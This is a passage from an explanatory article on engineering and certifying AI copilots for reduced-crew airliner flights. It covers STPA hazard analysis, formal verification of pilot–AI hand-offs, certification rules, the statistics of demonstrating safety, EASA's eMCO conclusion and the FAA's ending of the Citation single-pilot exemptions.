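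Johnson used the method to study how uncrewed aircraft could join military and civil flight operations, and identified hazardous situations and recommendations that were not in the official hazard analysis. Johnson also applied a version for accident investigation to a 2003 friendly-fire incident involving a Patriot missile in Iraq, and again produced findings that the official reports lacked. *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to teams of humans and autonomous systems.

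Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) have since used the method outside the United States, on real crews, in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*. They studied people training to operate Norwegian military drones. A mission operator assigned tasks while a vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries. The trainees switched between these roles and managed up to three drones. The analysis used voice recordings, system messages and observers' notes from a five-day course.

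Trainees sometimes couldn't tell whether a message from their partner was an order or a suggestion, especially around a change of roles, and this delayed tasks. With several drones in the air, alerts such as "new detection" came so often that operators missed some or responded late. The drones' automatic responses to a lost link or a low battery worked reliably, but operators were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritize and whether it would continue an earlier task.

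Each of these problems could occur in a cockpit with an AI copilot. A pilot who hears "turn left" needs to know whether it is a suggestion, a warning or a report of what the AI is already doing. Stensrud and colleagues recommend filtering and ranking alerts, and displaying each task's status and who has authority over it. They say the resulting changes improved coordination between operators and drones, but they give no before-and-after measurements. They also caution that simulators leave out some of the stress and time pressure of real flights, so good coordination in a simulator may not carry over.

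### Using the analysis before the design is fixed

Dangerous combinations are easiest to remove before anyone decides who gives which command. *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an STPA-Based Approach* (Poh, Leveson and Copeland, 2025) first uses STPA to identify the control responsibilities needed to keep the aircraft safe, and only then compares ways of dividing them between pilot and automation. In the descent example, this might lead a designer to give the AI sole authority over urgent avoidance manoeuvres, which would remove the overlap but also the pilot's ability to step in.

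More automation can increase the number of unsafe actions that engineers have to prevent. A 2016 study by John Thomas and Megan France, listed in MIT's catalogue of STPA research, examined four designs for automated car parking. Higher levels of automation reduced the effect of some unsafe driver actions but introduced new unsafe actions by both the driver and the car. Highly automated designs had 50 percent more unsafe control actions in total. As with the earlier count for ground copilots, this doesn't mean they are 50 percent more dangerous.

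HAIKU, the European project behind the COMBI diversion assistant, brought STPA into the design of a cockpit AI. In *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance*, dos Reis, Villani and colleagues (2024) treat the pilot and the assistant together as the system to be designed, whereas a conventional project would take the pilot as given and design only the assistant. Building on Kopeikin's work, the team drew an STPA control structure for both and used it to look for hazards. Meanwhile, people tried simple prototypes that divided the roles differently. The team hoped to use the same analysis later as material for certification. The project was half finished at the time of the paper, and the team planned to evaluate the approach at the end.

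### Proving that a hand-off follows its rules

Hazard analysis identifies combinations of actions that a design must prevent. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check whether the design prevents them. The proof covers every situation that the model of the system can produce, including those that nobody has run in a simulator.

The NASA-funded project AHMIIAS (Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems) applied formal verification to a crew of one pilot and one software copilot. Collins Aerospace ran it from 2021 to 2023 with the Florida Institute of Technology and Soar Technologies. The project used a model of the AW609, a tiltrotor that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. Davis's *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* describes the two situations the team studied, an unreliable sensor and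 an abandoned landing.

The team first described the pilot and the copilot as components of one system. Each had a contract stating what it may assume about the others and what it guarantees in return. Here is an invented example for the unreliable sensor. The copilot guarantees an alert within one second of two position sensors disagreeing. The pilot, assuming the alert is audible, guarantees to confirm the fault within five seconds. The copilot then guarantees to switch the sensor off within one second. If the crew must never use a faulty sensor for more than ten seconds, the contracts satisfy the requirement, because

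1 + 5 + 1 = 7 seconds.

The researchers could then introduce faults, including a pilot who responds late. If the pilot in the example takes 12 seconds, the total is 14 seconds and the proof fails. A designer could fix this by having the copilot switch off the sensor if the pilot hasn't answered within seven seconds of the alert. The longest possible total is then nine seconds, however slow the pilot is.

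Contracts show that the plan works, assuming each component does what its contract guarantees. To check this assumption for the copilot, the team translated its program into a form that could be read by a model checker, software that explores every state a model can reach. If a state violates a requirement, the model checker gives the sequence of events that led there. The team also ran the copilot in a flight simulator.

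The same technique suits the hand-off between pilot and AI described earlier, which has eight stages, from steady flight to fallback. The switch has two positions, the pilot believes that either the pilot or the AI is flying, and the AI's software records one or the other. This gives 8 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states, leaving out timers. In 32 of them, the pilot's belief and the AI's record disagree. One requirement might be that no such disagreement lasts more than three seconds, and another that every offer of control ends in acceptance, withdrawal or fallback.

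A model checker would find which of the 32 states the crew can reach, and how. If the model allows the AI's speech recognition to miss the pilot's acceptance, the checker would show the sequence in which the pilot starts to fly while the AI still records itself as flying. A simulator test might not include that error at that moment. The designer could then add a check of the switch position and run the proof again.

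Neogi and colleagues report another benefit of keeping the roles, requirements and assumptions in one model. When the AHMIIAS researchers changed who did what, the model helped them catch assumptions that now conflicted. They could also see early which changes would make the later safety assessment harder.

### The pilot in the proof

A proof about a human–AI crew can be mathematically correct and still not apply to some real flights, because it covers only the pilot behavior included in the model. In the sensor example, the modeled pilot can only confirm the fault on time or confirm it late. A real pilot might also switch off the wrong sensor, confirm without looking, or assume that the alert refers to something else.

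The figures in the model can also be wrong. A designer could prove that the hand-off is safe by assuming that pilots react to unreliable airspeed within ten seconds, but airline pilots took much longer in the simulator study described earlier. Boeing's assumptions about 737 MAX crews had the same weakness, and a model checker would not have detected it.

One way to reduce the problem is to let the modelled pilot do anything at any time, including nothing. Some requirements still hold under this model. A two-position switch selects exactly one controller whatever the pilot does, and the copilot's seven-second limit removes a faulty sensor. Requirements that need the pilot to do something useful, such as landing the aircraft after the AI has failed, can't hold. For those, the designer has to measure how real pilots behave and state the result as an assumption. Separating the two kinds of requirement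 would show a regulator where the safety of the crew depends on the pilot.

A model can also leave out a dangerous situation. Researchers at Iowa State University, whose work Neogi and colleagues summarise, concluded that nobody can rely on a proof for safety if the model omits the situations that matter. They developed another extension of STPA, called STPA+, to find such omissions before the proof begins. It looks for incorrect safety requirements, badly specified controllers, and controllers whose picture of the situation the model doesn't constrain properly. STPA and formal verification therefore work well together, since analysts can use STPA to decide what to include in the model and a model checker to work through its consequences.

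### Copilots that learn

Pilots differ in how early they want a warning that a position sensor may be unreliable, so the AHMIIAS team also tried a copilot that learned these preferences. It used reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its behaviour according to rewards. The researchers scripted the pilot's responses to alerts, and these responses provided the rewards. False alarms became less frequent when the copilot learned separate preferences for different sensor errors and phases of flight. The team proved that the copilot still met each of its requirements with this learning function.

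Deciding when to stop the learning was harder, and Neogi and colleagues call it "more an art than a science". They ran 50 trials and tracked the scores the copilot gave to alerting and to staying silent, which settled after about 35 trials. But the result depended on the starting values, and other reasonable choices could have produced a copilot that warned at a different point.

The proof was probably manageable because people had written the copilot's rules and training adjusted only the conditions for applying them. A large neural network has no such list of rules to translate for a model checker. Its designers may also be unable to write down what it should do. A computer can check whether a system meets the requirement "Switch off a faulty sensor within ten seconds", but it can't check "Notice when the pilot has misunderstood the situation" until somebody defines misunderstanding in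 terms of things the system can measure.

Language models also vary in their behaviour, as they did between runs of the same task in AeroCopilotBench. An analyst listing combinations of actions for such a copilot therefore can't rule one out just because the copilot behaved correctly last time. Neogi and colleagues warn that a learned component may stop meeting its specification when people use it outside the conditions it was trained for, such as with a pilot who prefers different alerts. They regard how to discover any unintended behaviour in such a system as an open question.

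Designers can instead limit what a learned system can do. In run-time assurance, simpler software checks each command from a neural network and replaces any that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) applies STPA to such a system and derives safety requirements for testing it. Run-time assurance makes verification easier because engineers can prove that the limits hold without understanding the network, but it protects only against dangers the simpler software can calculate, such as low speed or nearby ground. It would not stop an AI copilot from giving the pilot a convincing but wrong explanation.

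The checking software is also a controller, so it adds combinations to examine. If a pilot and an AI can each give or withhold two commands, there are 16 combinations. Adding checking software that can give the same commands raises the number to 2⁶, or 64. In one of the new combinations, the software lowers the nose to prevent a stall just as the pilot, who has noticed the same danger, pushes the stick forward. Each is responding correctly to the danger, but their combined inputs put the aircraft into a dive.

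## Testing the arrangement and getting it approved

To fly passengers with a reduced crew, an airline or manufacturer must convince a regulator that the aircraft meets the certification rules and that the flights will be at least as safe as those with two pilots. Equal safety is harder to show because two-pilot airliners crash so rarely that a direct comparison takes an enormous amount of flying.

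### Three rules written for people using equipment

Three of Europe's certification rules for large aeroplanes matter most here, and the American versions are very similar.

CS 25.1309 sets the limits described earlier on how often system failures may happen, and it prohibits any single failure from causing a catastrophe. It also requires the aircraft to warn the crew of unsafe conditions so that they can correct them. Engineers can therefore count the pilots' response as part of the protection, as Boeing did with MCAS, without giving the pilots a failure rate. An AI copilot, however, is installed equipment, so when it takes over one of the second pilot's tasks, that task becomes subject to a numerical failure limit that didn't apply to the pilot.

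A regulator could also ask what happens when the only pilot is incapacitated. The American figure given earlier was about 0.45 in-flight incapacitations per million hours. To keep the resulting crashes below one per billion hours, an automatic landing system would have to fail no more than once in 450 cases. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, conclude that an aircraft for SiPO must in practice be able to fly itself. The pilot would add value by deciding what to do about unforeseen events.

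CS 25.1302 requires the equipment that pilots use to behave predictably and unambiguously, to let them intervene and, as far as practicable, to help them manage their own mistakes. A language model that skips a step on one run and performs it on the next is hard to call predictable. The requirement about mistakes applies to pilots acting in good faith, so designers can't use it as guidance for an AI that may have to lock out a pilot who means harm.

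CS 25.1523 requires the manufacturer to show that the minimum crew is large enough, considering each person's workload, whether they can reach the controls, and the kind of flying. For SiPO, one pilot would have to manage flight path control, collision avoidance, navigation, communications, the aircraft's systems and command decisions in every phase of flight. Under this rule, an AI copilot counts only as equipment that reduces workload. Checking another pilot's work isn't one of the six tasks, so a design could pass the workload assessment even if it removes the cross-check between pilots.

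The rule's appendix also requires manufacturers to consider the incapacitation of one pilot, but only where the operating rules require at least two. If regulators changed the operating rules to allow one pilot, manufacturers would no longer have to consider incapacitation, even though it matters most when there is only one pilot.

Regulators attach conditions when they approve small jets for one pilot. The HondaJet, for example, must have a working autopilot and carry its emergency handbook, and nobody may significantly change the cockpit of such a jet without permission. But Rutten and colleagues reject simply extending these approvals to airliners. Regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because an airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many people.

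### Equivalent to what?

A new arrangement has an equivalent level of safety if it is at least as safe as the present two-pilot one. In its rulemaking task on eMCO, EASA aims for an "equivalent or higher level of safety". In the United States, an applicant for an exemption must show either equivalent safety or no adverse effect on safety, according to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026).

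The result depends on which two-pilot flights are used as the baseline. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two pilots in today's cockpit have ten accidents over some very large number of flights, and that a better cockpit would cut this to six with two pilots or nine with one. One pilot in the better cockpit passes the test against today's flights, but has three more accidents than two pilots would in the same cockpit. If airlines install the new equipment in two-pilot aircraft first, the baseline may be six accidents by the time anyone applies for eMCO.

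It also matters which part of the flight the comparison covers. The stated aim for eMCO is an equivalent *overall* level of safety, so an applicant could offset a riskier solo segment with a better-rested crew at landing. That might be a good trade, but a reviewer should see separate figures for the solo segment and the rest of the flight.

### Three million hours without an accident

Suppose accidents happen at random at a rate of λ per flight hour. The chance of having none in *n* hours is

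e^(−λ*n*).

If that chance is only 5 percent, *n* hours without an accident are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below λ. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

λ = 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a reduced crew has fewer than one accident per million hours, an applicant needs about 3 million flight hours without an accident. Twenty aircraft flying 4,000 hours a year each would take more than 37 years to fly that many. A single accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

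A design with a true rate of one accident in 10 million hours, ten times better than required, would still have a 26 percent chance of failing this test by having an accident in the first 3 million hours. Demonstrating the limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion hours, would take 3 billion hours, or decades of flying by all the world's airlines.

The same arithmetic applies to the record of two-pilot crews. Rutten and colleagues cite American data from the 1980s on 51 cases in which a pilot became incapacitated on a scheduled airliner. The other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. But 51 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 6 percent, while regulators assume a failure rate of one in 1,000 when they set medical standards.

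Hours flown with one version of an AI copilot are only indirect evidence about the next version, because retraining can unintentionally change how the copilot behaves in some situations.

### What simulators can show instead

A simulator makes rare events common. An airline might see all three airspeed probes blocked once in 100,000 hours, but a simulator can block them ten times a day. An applicant can therefore estimate the risk in two parts:

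accident rate = how often the failure happens × share of crews who mishandle it.

If the failure happens once in 100,000 hours and at most one crew in 100 mishandles it, it causes at most one accident in 10 million hours. The 3/*n* rule also applies to simulator runs, so showing that fewer than one hand-off in 100 fails takes about 300 hand-offs without a failure. If only five crews were tested, the number in EASA's sleep inertia experiment, and all succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent.

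This method becomes impractical when the permitted error rate is very low. The 737 MAX assessment needed crews to respond wrongly no more than once in 10,000 times, which would take 30,000 runs to confirm. If a design depends on pilots being that reliable, it's better to change the design. Tests of software alone are much faster, because a computer can run thousands of scenarios overnight. The automatic landing system that may fail only once in 450 cases would need about 1,350 successes in a row to confirm that rate.

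Simulators can also measure how many errors a crew misses. Researchers plant mistakes in clearances or fuel figures and compare two-pilot crews with a pilot and an AI. No trial can prove that the two miss exactly the same share, only that the new crew isn't worse by more than some margin *d*. If two-pilot crews miss a share *p*, each kind of crew must face roughly

12.4 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

planted errors. This gives an equally good crew an 80 percent chance of passing, and one that is worse by the full margin a 5 percent chance. If two-pilot crews miss 10 percent and the margin is 5 percentage points, each kind of crew needs about 450 errors. With a margin of 1 point, it needs about 11,000. The word "equivalent" therefore hides a decision about how much worse is acceptable, and the regulator should make that decision before seeing the results.

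The calculations assume that the runs are independent. Ten hand-offs by each of 30 pilots provide less information than one hand-off by each of 300, since a slow pilot will probably be slow every time. Pilots in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so they may react faster than they would after four quiet hours over the Atlantic.

### Pass criteria a reviewer could use

The criteria below are proposals, and no regulator has adopted them.

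| What to measure | How to test it | Proposed pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting incapacitation | Acted collapses and pilots who are really short of sleep, in a simulator | An alarm within 90 seconds on average, and never after more than four minutes |
| False alarms | A detector that records but can't act, on two-pilot airline flights | Fewer than one in 10,000 hours, shown by 30,000 hours without one |
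| Hand-off time | Unannounced failures at the worst time of night, each with a different pilot | The pilot has the aircraft under control before the deadline in 300 hand-offs out of 300 |
| Knowing who is flying | A comparison of the pilot's belief with the control switch in the same hand-offs | No disagreement that lasts more than three seconds |
| Missed errors | About 450 planted errors for each kind of crew | At most 5 percentage points more missed than by two-pilot crews |
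| Rare failures | Each dangerous combination from the hazard analysis | No loss of control in 60 runs of each |
| Software updates | All automated tests again, plus a sample of the crew tests | The same limits as for the original version |

Sixty runs without a failure only rule out a failure rate above 5 percent. At that rate, the combination being tested would have to occur less than once in 50 million hours to meet the limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours. More common combinations need more runs or a design that prevents them. The eMCO trials relied heavily on workload questionnaires, which are useful for finding problems but have no obvious pass mark for a reviewer to apply.

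### EASA's conclusion on eMCO

EASA has become more cautious since manufacturers first approached it. In February 2023, Reuters reported in *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* that the agency might allow limited solo flying as early as 2027. In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

The research project ended in June 2025. EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, eMCO flights "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" to be as safe as two-pilot flights. It named five areas of concern: fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, monitoring for incapacitation, cross-checks, and physiological needs such as toilet breaks.

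The researchers found that evidence for the safety of eMCO was missing. They did not show that eMCO is more dangerous, and they had few simulator crews and no details of the systems manufacturers plan to add. But an applicant has to demonstrate safety, so missing evidence is enough for a refusal.

EASA now wants to develop and evaluate a "smart cockpit" on normal two-pilot flights. It would reduce workload, monitor the crew's alertness and fitness, and protect against security threats. EASA will consider smaller crews only if data from those flights show that the technology improves safety.

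Two-pilot flights can supply those data quickly. Two hundred aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would accumulate 3 million hours in under four years. An AI copilot could run on these aircraft without access to the controls while researchers compared its callouts with those of the human pilot monitoring. That would measure false alarms and missed errors well, but it would not show how a pilot behaves after two hours alone. Studying that will eventually require tests in real flights. One cautious way would be to try solo segments on long flights that still carry a relief pilot, who would stay awake near the cockpit.

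### Rules for the AI itself

EASA is also writing rules for AI in aviation generally. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. As part of this work, EASA plans to amend the rules on aircrew and all related certification specifications, so the cockpit rules described above could change.

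Advanced automation is further from approval. EASA (2026) took comments on its June draft guidance until 12 August and called it a "vector of exploration".

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities ask applicants whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions, who is responsible when advanced automation makes a decision, and how the operator will notice if the system gets worse after approval. The agency added that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

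The same paper ties the amount of proof required to how much people rely on the AI. If an organisation fully and independently verifies an AI tool's output, the tool may need no formal qualification. EASA wrote this about tools that aviation organisations use. Under the same principle, an AI copilot would need less proof if the captain checked everything it did, but then it would save the captain little work.

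### The Citation exemptions

The FAA's recent decision on small jets concerns approvals that went wrong in service. For over forty years, the agency let some pilots fly alone in older Cessna Citation jets that were certified for two pilots. Closely related models, certified under the rules for small aircraft, can be flown by one pilot. When the FAA granted the first exemption in 1984, it had no data showing that flying those models with one pilot was less safe than flying the others with two. It expected the exemption to provide data for future rules.

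On 28 September 2026, it published its decision to end the exemptions, partly because of widespread non-compliance. A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, training in devices that the exemptions did not allow, and falsified records of pilots' checks. Of 14 training providers in one category, 13 lost their exemption or were refused an extension. The pilot in a May 2025 crash that killed six people aboard had received an improper check six months earlier, but investigators had not yet determined the cause.

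The FAA also found that, over 18 years, these Citations had about twice the accident rate of other Citations when both were flown by one pilot. This comparison doesn't measure how much a second pilot improves safety, because neither group had one. The rate is also per aircraft, not per flight hour. The exempted jets' hourly accident rate would be about the same as the other jets' if each flew twice as many hours, but about four times as high if each flew half as many.

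The third reason was that the exemptions belonged to training providers, who had no further contact with the pilots they trained, so a pilot might not know that an exemption had ended. The FAA notes that airlines remain responsible for their pilots, so this would be less of a problem for eMCO.

Business aviation groups disputed the data and, according to *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026), asked for a joint working group. In October they suggested extra training combined with a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an aircraft's design. *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA head Bryan Bedford said the idea deserved further examination but insisted on at least an equivalent level of safety. The agency announced no policy change or timetable. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation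 Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) adds that Bedford acknowledged the decision had looked abrupt but said it rested on years of data.

The case is a useful warning about what happens after approval, though it isn't evidence for or against AI-supported crews, since the exemptions didn't depend on an AI copilot. The FAA had hoped to learn from the exemptions, but four decades later it was still comparing accidents per aircraft. An approval for eMCO should require airlines to report from the first day on solo hours, hand-offs, alarms and early recalls of the resting pilot, and should include regular training audits.

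### What manufacturers, unions and regulators argue

Manufacturers argue that they would remove a pilot only from the quietest part of the flight. The Airbus and Dassault proposal that Reuters described barred pilots with medical conditions or too little experience from flying alone. In a 2022 presentation cited by Rutten and colleagues, Airbus also aimed to detect incapacitation and drowsiness, reduce workload, make the aircraft more resilient and limit the effects of errors. Together these measures might make a solo segment safer than today's cruise, in which two tired pilots have no such protection, but outsiders can't check this without the missing details.

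Pilots' unions reply that the second pilot guards against events nobody predicted, and critics quoted in DW's *Would you fly with one pilot in the cockpit?* (2025) make the same point when discussing automation. The 1980s data give the unions some support, because 32 incapacitations on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. But those aircraft had none of the automation now available.

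The international pilots' federation IFALPA welcomed EASA's conclusion. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes IFALPA as saying that "safety cannot be compromised for commercial convenience", though the federation accepts that the study is not a final verdict. The unions are right that whoever removes a safeguard should have to prove that the replacement works. But if nobody can measure what the second pilot contributes, no replacement could pass, even a safer one. The unions would have a stronger case if they said what evidence would change their minds.

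EASA's position would benefit passengers even if eMCO never happens. A drowsiness monitor or an AI cross-check can prevent accidents when two pilots are in the cockpit, and if the new equipment fails, both pilots are there to deal with it. Manufacturers would have to pay for the technology before knowing whether it will ever let airlines save on crews, so some may decide it isn't worth building.
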